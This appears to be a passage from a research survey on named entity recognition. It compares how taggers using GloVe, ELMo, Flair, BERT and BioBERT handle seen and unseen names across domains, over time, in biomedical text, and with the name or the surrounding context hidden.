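| Newswire | 77.0 | 79.6 | 82.9 | 80.4 | 84.7 | 3.3 |
| Magazines | 70.7 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 71.1 | 82.4 | 4.7 |
| Telephone conversation | 79.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 84.5 | 4.8 |
| Web text | 69.2 | 75.1 | 79.9 | 72.1 | 79.5 | 4.8 |

The researchers conclude that pretrained context mostly benefits the genres furthest from news. The large gains on telephone conversation and web text fit this, but newswire, the genre closest to the training data, gains more than broadcast conversation. Flair also fits the claim poorly, because it scores six points below GloVe with letters on telephone conversation. The genre scores don't separate seen from unseen names, so the extra gains could come from either group.

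### When context learned from labels stops helping

The same experiment shows how much the BiLSTM helps on new names. The baseline is ELMo[0] with the linear map, which has neither source of context.

| Test set | Neither | BiLSTM only | ELMo's context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 | 68.6 | 83.5 | 80.1 | 85.8 |
| OntoNotes* | 56.8 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 72.4 |
| WNUT* | 32.4 | 32.6 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

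Within CoNLL03, context learned from labels helps more than context learned in pretraining. On OntoNotes*, pretrained context helps more, though combining the two is still best. On WNUT*, the BiLSTM adds almost nothing on its own and slightly lowers the score when ELMo already provides context. The researchers suggest that what the BiLSTM learned from news sentences does not fit user-written text, while ELMo's language models learned from a much larger and more varied corpus.

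Overall F1 on WNUT* is only slightly lower with the BiLSTM than with the linear map, by 1.4 points for ELMo and 0.8 for BERT, and the standard deviations between runs are as high as 1.2. For ELMo, the largest loss is on exact matches, where F1 falls from 61.1 to 55.8. The BiLSTM and ELMo's context provide some of the same information, so each adds less when the other is present, which is why the gains from ELMo's context on CoNLL03 and OntoNotes* are smaller in the first table than with the linear map.

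### Other tests with different baselines

Fu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CoNLL03 and on WNUT16, a Twitter dataset. Their seen group contains only names that always had the same label in training as in the test set, and their unseen group contains names that never appear in training. All their taggers use an LSTM and a CRF. When ELMo replaced the character-level network used alongside GloVe, F1 on CoNLL03 fell from 98.32 to 98.08 for seen names and rose from 89.74 to 93.08 for unseen ones. On WNUT16, F1 rose 4.3 points from 86.12 for seen names and 6.5 points from 40.06 for unseen ones, so ELMo removed about 31% of the errors on seen names and 11% on unseen ones. As on WNUT*, which group benefits more depends on the measure.

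They also tested taggers whose word vectors started from random numbers, which shows what GloVe contributes. With a letter network in both taggers, GloVe added 4.2 points on seen names in CoNLL03 and 10.8 on unseen ones. On WNUT16, it added 37.2 points on seen names and 21.2 on unseen ones. The tagger with random vectors scored 48.88 on the seen names there, so it had failed to learn many of the names in its training data.

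A broader comparison suggests that fixed word vectors account for much of the reduction in the performance gap between names with high and low label consistency. *Interpretable Multi-dataset Evaluation for Named Entity Recognition* (Fu, Liu and Neubig, 2020) tested twelve taggers on six datasets. It grouped test names by label consistency, the share of a name's occurrences in the training data that carry the same label as in the test. Low values cover ambiguous names as well as unseen ones. The standard deviation of F1 across these groups averaged 16.0 points for a tagger with a letter network and random word vectors. It fell to 12.0 when GloVe replaced the random vectors, and to 11.4 when ELMo then replaced the letter network. Even taggers with BERT or Flair failed on names with low label consistency.

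The result also depends on the baseline in Arora, May and colleagues (2020), *Contextual Embeddings*. They split the words of the CoNLL03 validation set by how often each occurs in the training set, and compared frozen BERT with random vectors and with GloVe. BERT's lead over random vectors was 5.0 points larger on the rarer half. Its lead over GloVe did not grow in this way, because GloVe also contains knowledge about words missing from the labelled data. The larger benefit on rarer words therefore holds only against random vectors, although Taillé cites this work as confirmation that BERT is more useful on less familiar mentions. The test also counts words instead of whole names, and its rarer half includes words that occur in training.

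### Fine-tuned encoders

Tu and Lignos tested BERT in its usual, fine-tuned form, which the 2020 study did not. They fine-tuned BERT models on four corpora and compared them with taggers that use LSTMs for both letters and words. They report recall for all mentions and for unseen ones, counting a mention as unseen if its name does not appear in the training data or does not appear there with the same type. Recall on seen mentions follows from these figures and the share of unseen mentions, because overall recall is the weighted average of recall on the two groups.

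In English OntoNotes, 30.3% of mentions are unseen. BERT's recall is 89.84 overall and 79.97 on unseen mentions, which implies 94.1 on seen ones. The table shows the same calculation for each corpus. ReCoNLL is the corrected version of CoNLL03, and "missed names recovered" is the gain divided by the share of names that the LSTM tagger missed.

| Corpus | Seen: LSTM, BERT | Unseen: LSTM, BERT | Gain: seen, unseen | Missed names recovered: seen, unseen |
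|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoNLL, English | 96.4, 96.4 | 86.9, 87.9 | 0.0, 1.0 | 0%, 8% |
| OntoNotes, English | 92.3, 94.1 | 72.7, 80.0 | 1.8, 7.3 | 24%, 27% |
| CoNLL-2002, Spanish | 85.8, 92.7 | 70.6, 83.0 | 6.9, 12.5 | 48%, 42% |
| CoNLL-2002, Dutch | 90.6, 97.7 | 66.3, 86.7 | 7.1, 20.3 | 76%, 60% |

Measured in points, fine-tuned BERT helps more on unseen names in all four corpora. By the other measure, it helps more on unseen names in English but more on seen names in Spanish and Dutch. This calculation uses recall, which is a true proportion, so it avoids the problem of treating F1 as an accuracy. Tu and Lignos think the systems were less optimised for Spanish and Dutch, so the gains in those languages may partly reflect weak baselines.

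BERT's one-point gain on ReCoNLL came with lower overall precision than the LSTM tagger's (91.04 against 91.92) and slightly lower overall F1 (91.70 against 91.91). BERT found more of the unseen names but also made more false predictions, which recall does not measure. In English OntoNotes, both its precision and its recall were higher. Each of these tests stays within one corpus, so they support the in-domain result but are not evidence for or against the larger gains on OntoNotes* and WNUT*.

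Fine-tuning can change how a tagger uses context even when its benchmark score barely changes. In *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) collected Wikipedia sentences in which the name suggests one type but nearby words indicate another, such as a sentence about the Japanese city of Obama. After training on CoNLL03, frozen BERT with an LSTM scored 38.3 on these sentences and fine-tuned BERT scored 75.5. On the ordinary CoNLL03 test set, they scored 91.9 and 92.2. The results with frozen encoders may therefore understate what BERT can do with a new name in an informative sentence, although these sentences were chosen for misleading names, not unseen ones.

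Every out-of-domain test in the 2020 study uses a tagger trained on CoNLL03, so the evidence is narrower than the number of configurations suggests. The researchers chose this setup because labelled data in practice tends to be scarcer and less varied than the text a system has to process. A tagger trained on the more varied OntoNotes might gain less from pretrained context.

Some of the gain may also come from names the model already met in pretraining. BERT's pretraining text included English Wikipedia, which describes many of the people, companies and places in the news. Taillé observes that ELMo seems to favour frequent word sequences, such as "McDonald's" and the television programme "Sixty Minutes". Both names are well known, even though they do not appear in the labelled NER training data. Comparing ELMo with ELMo[0] cannot separate recognising such a phrase from working out the type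 of an unfamiliar name, because both abilities come from the layers that ELMo[0] leaves out.

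## Why does the difference between seen and unseen names grow in some new domains and shrink in others?

The gap between seen and unseen names grows in a new domain if unseen names lose more points than seen ones, and shrinks if seen names lose more. Researchers have found both. When Augenstein and colleagues trained their taggers on OntoNotes newswire instead of each corpus's own training data, the average gap fell from 28.8 to 8.4 points. In *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, the ELMo tagger's gap between exact matches and new names rose from 10.1 points on CoNLL03 to 21.9 on OntoNotes* and 19.3 on WNUT*.

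Much of the disagreement comes from the designs of the two experiments, and the rest comes from seen names, which remained easy on OntoNotes* but became much harder in the 2017 tests. Contextual pretraining does not explain the disagreement, because the 2020 study's GloVe tagger lacks it and its gap between seen and unseen names widened even more, from 14.0 to 36.3 and 40.6 points.

### Changing the test data or the training data

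The 2020 study trains on CoNLL03 and changes the test set, while the 2017 study keeps each test set and changes the training data. When the test set changes, the gap can widen just because the new names in that set are harder for any tagger. The 2020 study also trained the same taggers on OntoNotes* itself, which makes it possible to check for this. The table shows the gap between exact matches and new names for the BiLSTM tagger.

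| Input | CoNLL03, trained on CoNLL03 | OntoNotes*, trained on OntoNotes* | OntoNotes*, trained on CoNLL03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 14.0 | 32.4 | 36.3 |
| GloVe + letters | 12.2 | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| ELMo[0] | 12.3 | 21.4 | 27.5 |
| ELMo | 10.1 | 17.2 | 21.9 |
| Flair | 11.9 | 21.7 | 31.9 |
| BERT | 13.5 | 15.8 | 21.6 |

With ELMo, the gap on OntoNotes* is 17.2 points when the tagger is trained on OntoNotes* and 21.9 when it is trained on CoNLL03. The mismatch between training and test data therefore accounts for 4.7 points of the rise from 10.1 to 21.9, which is less than half. For the other inputs, the mismatch adds between 3.9 and 10.2 points. The gap therefore widens out of domain, but by less than the headline comparison suggests. This comparison is also imperfect, because the training set determines which names are new. New names make up 11% of OntoNotes* mentions for a tagger trained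 on OntoNotes* and 30% for one trained on CoNLL03.

In the 2017 study, the size of the training sets matters more. Its scores on unseen names fall only slightly on average because large rises on some test sets offset large falls on others. The table shows F1 for six of the test sets, each averaged over the three taggers.

| Test set | Names in its own training data | Seen: own data, newswire | Unseen: own data, newswire | Gap: own data, newswire |
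|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMBC tweets | 321 | 61.9, 37.0 | 26.5, 37.8 | 35.4, −0.8 |
| MUC 7 test | 552 | 86.9, 66.4 | 48.7, 63.2 | 38.2, 3.2 |
| Ritter tweets | 816 | 82.9, 41.9 | 37.5, 42.6 | 45.4, −0.6 |
| ACE broadcast conversation | 1,157 | 76.4, 67.4 | 34.5, 40.8 | 41.9, 26.6 |
| ACE newswire | 2,624 | 78.0, 65.6 | 37.8, 45.7 | 40.2, 19.9 |
| CoNLL03 Test B | 20,061 | 93.3, 54.9 | 84.4, 59.5 | 8.9, −4.7 |

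The first five corpora have small training sets, so the taggers learned too little from them to recognise new names. Training instead on the much larger OntoNotes newswire improved the scores on unseen names despite the change of domain. Some of the in-corpus gaps between seen and unseen names are also unreliable. UMBC's in-corpus score for seen names, for example, is based on only the 13 of its 189 test names that occur in its own training data.

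CoNLL03 has a large training set of its own, and the score on unseen names there fell by 25 points. The gap between seen and unseen names within CoNLL03 was 8.9 points, close to the 10.1 that the 2020 study found for ELMo. Both studies also find that unseen names become harder to recognise when a large training set from the same source is replaced by one from elsewhere, but they disagree about seen names.

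The gap can also shrink because a tagger fails on both seen and unseen names. On ACE's lower-case broadcast news, average scores fell from 71.2 to 5.0 for seen names and from 28.3 to 2.6 for unseen ones, which reduced the gap from 42.9 points to 2.4.

### Why seen names held up in one study only

The two studies test transfer between CoNLL03 and OntoNotes in opposite directions. A GloVe tagger trained on CoNLL03 scores 93.7 on exact matches in OntoNotes*, only 1.4 points less than on CoNLL03. The 2017 taggers, trained on OntoNotes newswire, averaged 54.9 on seen names in CoNLL03, down from 93.3.

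Only the 2020 study requires a seen name to have had the same type in training. A name that had only another type in training can be harder to recognise than one that was never labelled there. Tu and Lignos measured recall on both kinds. In the corrected English CoNLL03 data, their LSTM tagger with letter input found 75.3% of the names seen only with another type and 87.3% of those never labelled. In Spanish, the figures were 46.3% and 71.7%. BERT did better on both kinds, with 85.3% and 88.0% in English and 51.3% and 84.6% in Spanish. The English results for names seen only with another type come from just 85 mentions.

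Names with conflicting types are too rare within one corpus to matter much, but they are probably more common when the training data come from elsewhere. In CoNLL03's sports reports, a city's name often stands for its team, and a tagger trained on general newswire will have learned most of these names as places. In the CoNLL03 test set, 13.7% of organisation mentions, about 228, have a written form that also appears there with another type. OntoNotes newswire covers about 35% of CoNLL03's mentions, or roughly 1,750 in the test set. If these included all 228 and the tagger got every one wrong, recall on seen names would fall by about 13 points. It fell by 48, from 91.9% to 43.9%. This suggests that conflicting types explain a minority of the loss, though the estimate is rough because some teams may appear in the test set only as teams.

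The 2020 study's choice of types also favours seen names. Its OntoNotes* includes nationalities and languages as miscellaneous names, and 78% of these mentions are exact matches with CoNLL03. Words such as "French" seldom need another label, so they should raise the score on exact matches. The 2017 study leaves out nationalities and languages and treats buildings and other facilities as locations, whereas the 2020 study drops OntoNotes types with no counterpart in CoNLL03.

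But different guidelines cannot be the whole explanation. OntoNotes broadcast news and newswire follow the same guidelines, yet Stanford NER's score on seen names in broadcast news fell from 95.6 to 61.0 after newswire training. Its score on unseen names fell from 75.5 to 35.3, so the gap on this test set widened from 20.1 to 25.7 points, as it did in the 2020 study.

That fall is suspiciously large. Stanford NER's overall F1 on broadcast news was 47.9 after training on another part of the same collection. The 2020 study's tagger with GloVe and letters scored 86.3 on the same genre, even though its training data, CoNLL03, was less closely related. The newer network, different entity types and different test split may explain some of the 38-point gap, but there may also have been a problem in preparing the 2017 data.

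Scoring rules are a less likely cause of the shrinking gap. The false alarms that the 2017 study leaves out do not affect recall, and the gap in recall also shrank, from 30.2 to 3.7 points. Average recall on unseen names stayed at about 43.1%, while recall on seen names fell from 73.3% to 46.8%. The 2020 study does not report recall separately, so false alarms could still affect the size of its gaps.

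On balance, the 2020 results are better evidence of how a neural tagger trained on one large news corpus performs on text from another source. The 2017 average mainly reflects small training sets and the unexplained sharp drop in performance on seen names.

### How much of the loss comes from having more unseen names?

The overall F1 of the ELMo tagger falls from 91.8 on CoNLL03 to 83.4 on OntoNotes*. Two things change at once: exact matches make up a smaller share of the mentions, and the tagger scores lower within each group. A simple calculation separates them by treating overall F1 as a weighted average:

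F1 ≈ s<sub>exact</sub>F<sub>exact</sub> + s<sub>partial</sub>F<sub>partial</sub> + s<sub>new</sub>F<sub>new</sub>

Here s is a group's share of the mentions and F is its score. The equation would be exact for recall but is approximate for F1. The approximation is close, since it gives 91.7 for CoNLL03 and 83.5 for OntoNotes*.

| Mentions | Share in CoNLL03, OntoNotes* | F1 on CoNLL03, OntoNotes* | Loss from the lower score |
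|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 52%, 42% | 95.9, 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Partial | 20%, 28% | 89.2, 79.2 | 2.8 |
| New | 28%, 30% | 85.8, 72.4 | 4.0 |

If the share of names in each group changed to that of OntoNotes* but the tagger kept its CoNLL03 score on each group, F1 would be 91.0. The changed mix of names therefore lowers F1 by about 0.7 points. Lower scores within the groups account for the other 7.5 points, almost all of it on partial matches and new names. If the scores are changed before the shares, the mix accounts for 1.6 points and the scores for 6.6, so lower scores explain most of the drop in either order.

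The tagger's score thus drops mostly because unfamiliar names are harder to recognise in OntoNotes*, and only slightly because there are more of them. With GloVe alone, the change in the mix of names accounts for 1.1 points of the drop and lower recognition scores account for 11.1, of which 7.1 come from new names. Most of ELMo's advantage in this transfer comes from new names.

The same calculation gives a different result for WNUT*, where exact, partial and new mentions make up 7%, 14% and 78%. The mix of names accounts for between 4.7 and 9.6 points of a total loss of about 51, depending on the order of the calculation. The score on exact matches falls from 95.9 on CoNLL03 to 55.8 on WNUT*. Even if every name in WNUT* were an exact match, a tagger with that score would still be 36 points below its overall result on CoNLL03, so novelty alone cannot explain why user-written text is so difficult.

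Spelling cannot explain the loss on exact matches either, because these names are identical to a training mention, including capitalisation. Other possible causes include unfamiliar sentence structure, familiar strings used with a different meaning, differences in annotation, and words wrongly tagged as names. The gap is slightly smaller on WNUT* than on OntoNotes* because the tagger also becomes poor at recognising seen names on WNUT*.

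### Seen and unseen names differ in other ways

Tu and Lignos found that in the corrected CoNLL03 test set, about 51% of unseen mentions are persons and 11% are locations, while only 8% of seen mentions are persons and 46% are locations. Persons are also unseen more often than locations in Spanish news (68.9% against 24.4%) and Dutch news (72.6% against 36.8%).

In CoNLL03, persons have the most unseen names but are also the easiest type to recognise, perhaps because they often appear in lists of players and results. Stanford NER, trained and tested on that corpus, scored 90.5 on persons, 89.2 on locations and 81.5 on organisations. The raw gap within CoNLL03 may therefore understate how much harder a new name is than a familiar name of the same type, whereas it would overstate this if persons were hard to recognise.

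Many more organisations are unseen out of domain. For a tagger trained on CoNLL03, the share of organisations that are exact matches falls from 54% in CoNLL03 to 18% in OntoNotes*, while the share for persons barely changes. If organisations are as hard in OntoNotes* as in CoNLL03, this change alone would widen the gap between seen and unseen names. The 2020 study reports overlap by type but breaks down scores only by novelty, so we can't tell from its results how much of the widening comes from organisations.

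Frequency, length and consistency of labelling also differ. Fu and colleagues examined eight such properties in *Interpretable Multi-dataset Evaluation for Named Entity Recognition*. Four are the length of the name, the length of its sentence, and the sentence's density of names and of words missing from the training set. The other four are the training frequency and label consistency of the whole name and of its words. They used a rank correlation to measure how strongly F1 rose or fell with each property, and the standard deviation to measure how widely F1 varied between groups of names sorted by that property.

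For a tagger with ELMo and GloVe, averaged over six datasets, F1 had a correlation of 0.93 with the frequency of the whole name, 0.87 with its label consistency and −0.92 with its length. When names were grouped by each of these properties, the standard deviation of F1 across groups was 13.4, 11.4 and 6.4 points respectively, compared with 4.0 points when they were grouped by sentence length. Across datasets, label consistency and name length were the properties most reliably related to performance. The frequency of individual words mattered in some datasets and hardly at all in others.

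A simple comparison of seen and unseen names mixes these effects. An unseen name has a training frequency of zero and falls in the lowest group for label consistency. Long names are harder to delimit and less likely to recur word for word. A fairer test would compare seen and unseen names of the same type and length in similar sentences.

Their last experiment suggests that genres differ in how much the surrounding sentences help a tagger. When they gave a BERT tagger several consecutive sentences at a time instead of one, F1 on OntoNotes web text rose from 66.35 to 76.42, and names with low label consistency gained most in all five datasets they analysed. F1 did not improve on the tweets of WNUT16, which the researchers attribute to the lack of connection between one tweet and the next. When the name itself is uninformative, the rest of an article often provides useful context, but other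 tweets seldom do.

### The effect of time

Most cross-domain tests change subject, genre, period and annotation guidelines together. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (Liu and Ritter, 2022) tried to change only the period. The CoNLL03 test set consists almost entirely of Reuters articles from 5 to 7 December 1996, so Liu and Ritter collected Reuters articles from 5 to 7 December 2020 and annotated about the same number of words in the same style. When they relabelled articles from the old test set, their labels agreed with the originals at an F1 of 95.5.

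They trained more than 20 taggers on the original CoNLL03 training data and tested them on both sets. The changes below are relative, so a fall from 90 to 81 is −10%. Stanford NER lost 13.3%, a tagger with ELMo 5.7% and the large version of BERT 2.0%. The large version of RoBERTa, a later encoder similar to BERT but trained on more text, gained 0.6%. Training data from 1996 was thus still good enough for the best encoders to tag news from 2020.

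Results for older networks depend heavily on the implementation. Three taggers that combine GloVe with recurrent networks lost 6.5%, 15.1% and 20.3%, so a single figure for "taggers without contextual pretraining" would be misleading. The subject of the pretraining text also seems to matter. SciBERT, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained on scientific papers, lost 8.9%.

Liu and Ritter also tested whether the taggers had over-adapted to a test set that researchers had reused for almost 20 years. They redivided the original dataset into new training, development and test parts. Most taggers did at least as well on the new split, including most of those that had lost points on the 2020 articles. The dataset's age therefore explains the lost points better than overuse of the test set does, although Liu and Ritter tried only one new split.

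To test whether the pretraining text or the labelled data was out of date, they retrained ELMo and Flair on a billion words of news from 2016 to 2019 and left the labelled data unchanged.

| Encoder | News used for pretraining | F1 on 1996 articles | F1 on 2020 articles | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | up to 2011 | 92.36 | 87.08 | −5.7% |
| ELMo | 2016–2019 | 92.11 | 90.79 | −1.4% |
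| Flair | up to 2011 | 92.46 | 87.31 | −5.6% |
| Flair | 2016–2019 | 90.91 | 88.46 | −2.7% |

Pretraining ELMo on newer unlabelled text recovered 3.7 points on the 2020 articles, with no new labels. The names seen in the labelled data were the same for both versions of the model, so the improvement must come from what the encoder learned in pretraining. The newer text may have included the newer names themselves, or newer ways of writing about such names. When Liu and Ritter continued RoBERTa's pretraining on news from single years between 2007 and 2019, later years also tended to give better results, with a correlation of 0.55.

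These are overall scores, so they do not show whether the gap between seen and unseen names widened. Liu and Ritter leave the role of changing names to future research.

The effect of time is harder to isolate over longer periods. *A Study of Temporal Fusion Strategies for Named Entity Recognition* (2026) deals with historical documents, where scanning errors and changes in the language accompany the turnover of names. It gives the network each document's year as an extra input and compares places to insert it.

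*Konooz* (2025), a corpus of Arabic in many domains and dialects, measures the distance between domains directly. It uses maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two collections of texts after a program has represented them as numbers. Finance and economics are close, at 1.1, while art is far from both science and sport, at 13. The corpus is further still from three older datasets, which matches the large drop in performance when taggers are moved between them. This distance describes whole collections, so it can help predict the overall drop but not whether performance will fall more on seen or unseen names.

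### New synonyms and new concepts in biomedical text

In specialist text, an unseen name may refer to a concept that appears in the training data under another name. Motrin and ibuprofen are the same drug, but a tagger trained on one name has no direct evidence about the other. Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, separate such cases using medical databases that give each concept an identifier. They call a test mention memorisable if both its written form and its identifier occur in the training data, a synonym if only the identifier does, and a new concept if neither does.

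They compared BERT with BioBERT, which has the same architecture but additional pretraining on biomedical papers. The table shows recall in percent.

| Test data | Mentions | Share | BERT | BioBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | memorisable | 65.4% | 95.0 | 95.5 | 0.5 |
| | synonym | 24.3% | 79.0 | 80.9 | 1.9 |
| | new concept | 10.3% | 70.7 | 84.1 | 13.4 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | memorisable | 62.3% | 91.5 | 93.3 | 1.8 |
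| | synonym | 22.6% | 64.0 | 74.9 | 10.9 |
| | new concept | 15.1% | 63.4 | 73.7 | 10.3 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | memorisable | 64.3% | 97.0 | 97.8 | 0.8 |
| | synonym | 8.5% | 72.4 | 82.1 | 9.7 |
| | new concept | 27.2% | 81.1 | 87.0 | 5.9 |

BioBERT's recall is 11 to 20 points lower on the two unseen groups than on memorisable mentions, but almost all of its advantage over BERT is on the unseen groups. Pretraining on text from the target domain can therefore narrow the gap between seen and unseen names even when the labelled data stay the same.

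A new concept can be easier to recognise than a new synonym. BioBERT's recall is higher on new concepts than on new synonyms for chemicals and in NCBI-disease, and about equal for the diseases in BC5CDR. The result for chemicals may be because a new chemical often has a name built from familiar parts, whereas a synonym such as a brand name can be unlike anything in the training data.

Memorisable names in these corpora are also unusually consistent in meaning. A program that only looks up the training names finds 96.7% of the memorisable diseases in BC5CDR, more than BioBERT does. Such a lookup is much less reliable on CoNLL03, where the same name can stand for a city in one sentence and a team in the next. But even after Kim and Kang added every synonym listed in the databases, the lookup found only 32.9% of the synonyms in BC5CDR's disease mentions and 13.8% of those in NCBI-disease.

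Different ways of counting overlap can give opposite impressions of the same benchmark. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* finds low overlap of concept identifiers in NCBI-disease and concludes that the benchmark requires systems to handle new concepts. Kim and Kang find that only about one test mention in ten refers to a new concept. The low overlap is a Jaccard score, which falls when the training set contains many concepts that are absent from the test set, even if most test mentions refer to concepts seen in training.

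The distinction between names and the things they refer to matters outside medicine too. In *Padārtha*, the benchmark of classical Sanskrit, 50.5% of test mentions have a written form that is absent from training, partly because its makers chose verses with rare names. Sanskrit nouns also change their endings with their role in the sentence, and the epic often replaces a name with an epithet, such as Vṛkodara, "he of the voracious appetite", for the hero Bhīma. Many unseen forms may therefore refer to characters whom the training verses mention often, and a simple count of spellings cannot distinguish these forms from the names of new characters.

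Some new names are difficult mainly because of their form. Kim and Kang collected 5,000 sentences from medical abstracts that contain "COVID-19", a disease absent from both of the training sets they used. BioBERT found 45.7% of the occurrences after training on NCBI-disease but only 3.4% after training on the diseases in BC5CDR. When Kim and Kang shortened the name to "COVID" in the same sentences, recall rose to 85.8% and 55.1%, respectively. The two forms were equally new to BioBERT and the surrounding words were the same, so the ending "-19" caused much of the failure.

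The two datasets also differ in how often their disease names are abbreviations. Abbreviations make up 32.7% of the new-concept mentions in the NCBI-disease test set, against 7.2% in BC5CDR's disease mentions. Kim and Kang then replaced some disease names in the training data with names shaped like "COVID-19". With the stronger of two versions of this replacement, recall on "COVID-19" rose to 56.6% for taggers trained on NCBI-disease and 27.6% for those trained on BC5CDR. A tagger's recall on new names in a specialist domain thus depends partly on whether its training data includes names of a similar shape.

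## Do models rely on the name or on the words around it?

BioBERT's trouble with "COVID-19" came largely from the form of the name, since it did much better on "COVID" in the same sentences. Other experiments separate the name from the words around it more systematically, by hiding one or the other or by putting a different name into the same sentence. In these experiments, taggers use both but depend more on the name. Pretrained encoders do better than older taggers when the name is unfamiliar or misleading, but they still make many errors even when the rest of the sentence leaves little doubt about the name's type.

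### Three sources of evidence

Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, give the example "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917". Even if this name is missing from the labelled data, a tagger could recognise it as a person in three ways:

- from its form, because it has two capitalised words and "-ov" is a common ending of Slavic surnames;
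- from its similarity to known names, because "Nicholas" is a common first name and its pretrained vector resembles those of other first names;
- from its context, because only a person can abdicate a throne.

The first two are internal evidence, which comes from the name itself, and the third is external evidence.

The distinction between seen and unseen names is less clear when a model represents them similarly. Brown clustering, an older method that groups words by the words around them, can give John, George, James and Bob the same representation, so a tagger that has learned one of these names has in effect learned the others too.

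Contexts also differ in how much they reveal about a name's type. In "The CEO of X resigned", X has to be an organisation, whatever the name is. Agarwal and colleagues call such contexts constraining. Many sentences lack such a context. Ghaddar and colleagues point out that in "James won the league", only the name indicates that the winner is a person and not a team.

### Hiding the name or the sentence

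Agarwal and colleagues measured the two kinds of evidence by building taggers that lack one of them. Their GloVe taggers work as follows:

- The word-only version labels each word from its GloVe vector and ignores the rest of the sentence.
- The context-only version reads the sentence from both ends with two LSTMs. It represents a word by the left-to-right state just before it and the right-to-left state just after it, so the word itself never enters.
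- The full version is an ordinary BiLSTM-CRF.

The word-only version of BERT was fine-tuned on single words. The context-only version is the full fine-tuned model, with one word at a time replaced by a reserved placeholder from BERT's vocabulary during testing only.

The table gives F1 for individual words rather than whole names, so the scores can't be compared with those in earlier sections. The lookup table gives each word the label it had most often in training. The first two columns show taggers trained on CoNLL03, and the last shows taggers trained and tested on MUC-6, another newswire corpus.

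| Tagger | Evidence | CoNLL03 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | word | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| GloVe | word | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| GloVe | context | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| GloVe | both | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| BERT | word | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT | context | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
| BERT | both | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |

On CoNLL03, BERT scores almost 29 points higher when it sees only the word than when it sees only the context. On Wikipedia text, the word-only score drops by 22 points while the context-only score barely changes, so the gap shrinks to six points.

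Word-only recall falls from 80.5% on the CoNLL03 test set to 54.8% on the Wikipedia text because fewer of the Wikipedia name words occur in the CoNLL03 training data. About 65% of the name words in the test set occur there, compared with 42% of those in the Wikipedia text.

The context-only score is stable only because a rise in recall, from 64.1% to 76.2%, offsets a fall in precision, from an already low 43.1% to 39.7%. If types are ignored, BERT finds 91.5% of the name words in the Wikipedia text without seeing them, but more than half of the words it marks are not part of a name. The published counts imply that it wrongly marks about one in five ordinary words as part of a name, compared with about one in 40 when it can see the word. Many gaps in a sentence could hold a name. When "October" was hidden in a CoNLL03 sentence about a brawl with "restaurant owners in October", BERT labelled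 the gap as a location.

Context seems more useful than the name itself for choosing a name's type. Among the Wikipedia name words that each version of BERT found, the context-only version gave the right type to about 83% and the word-only version to about 66%. The two versions found different words, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that much of the context-only version's low score comes from difficulty telling which words are names, a task that capital letters usually make easy.

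The design also affects the context-only score. It hides only one word at a time, so BERT can still see "Nicholas" when "Romanov" is hidden, and the supposed context includes part of the name. On the other hand, BERT never saw the placeholder during fine-tuning, which may have lowered its score.

The GloVe tagger's context-only score falls from 59.8 to 30.2 on Wikipedia text. The contexts a tagger learns can be as specific to a corpus as the names are. About 32% of the organisations in the CoNLL03 test set appear in sentences with sports scores, such as "France 0 Italy 1", and none of those in the Wikipedia text do. In the MUC-6 test set, 35% of person names follow a title such as "Mr.", which helps explain why context works better there.

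To see what a tagger uses when it has both kinds of evidence, Agarwal and colleagues built a gated version. It combines a word vector w and a context vector c into

g<sub>w</sub>w + g<sub>c</sub>c

where the network computes the two gates, g<sub>w</sub> and g<sub>c</sub>, from both vectors and keeps them between 0 and 1. For name words, the context gate averages 0.906 whether the prediction is right or wrong. The word gate averages 0.831 for correct predictions and 0.651 for errors.

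The researchers conclude that the tagger relies too much on the word. But the gate values would be the same if the network lowered the word gate for unfamiliar words and then made more errors because the context gave too little information. A gate also only scales a vector, so its value does not show how much that vector contributed to the decision. The scores with hidden words are stronger evidence of reliance on the name.

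### How much can context reveal?

A low context-only score could mean that taggers use context poorly or that the context contains too little information. To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues showed people CoNLL03 sentences with one word missing and asked whether the missing word was a person, an organisation, a location, a miscellaneous name or an ordinary word. Three annotators judged each case and could choose several options. The option with the most votes counted as their answer.

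On 20 cases that the context-only GloVe tagger had labelled correctly, the annotators got 17 right. They did much worse on 200 cases that the tagger had got wrong:

| Annotators' answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 23.5% |
| Agreed on a wrong answer | 111 | 55.5% |
| No majority | 42 | 21.0% |

People who saw the sentences with a word removed could tell that a country was missing from a list of members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. But they thought the missing word in "the granddaughter of ___'s Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini" was a person, when it was "Italy". When people saw only the missing words from the same 200 cases, they labelled 132 correctly. That comparison is biased in favour of the word, because the researchers had selected cases where the context-only tagger failed.

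The study allows only a rough estimate of the highest score possible from context alone, because all 200 cases were errors and some were ordinary words. The context-only GloVe tagger found and correctly labelled 52.1% of the name words in CoNLL03. If people could recover 23.5% of the rest, the total would rise to about 63%, far below the full tagger's 91.3%. By this estimate, a human reader could not tell the type of roughly a third of the name words from the context in a single sentence.

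This is not a strict limit for models. With the word hidden, BERT was right in 65.9% of the cases that people solved and in 49.3% of those they did not. The researchers suggest that BERT had learned from similar contexts in the training data. Always choosing the better prediction from the two context-only taggers would give an F1 of 83.7 on CoNLL03 and 79.0 on Wikipedia text. That requires knowing the answers and counts every lucky guess, so no real combination of the two could be expected to score as high.

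*Practical Named Entity Recognition*, a 2023 doctoral thesis, makes the general argument for such a limit. According to the thesis, a tagger's ability to generalise depends on how common constraining contexts are and how accurately a system can identify them. In all other contexts, generalisation depends on which names appeared in the model's training or pretraining data.

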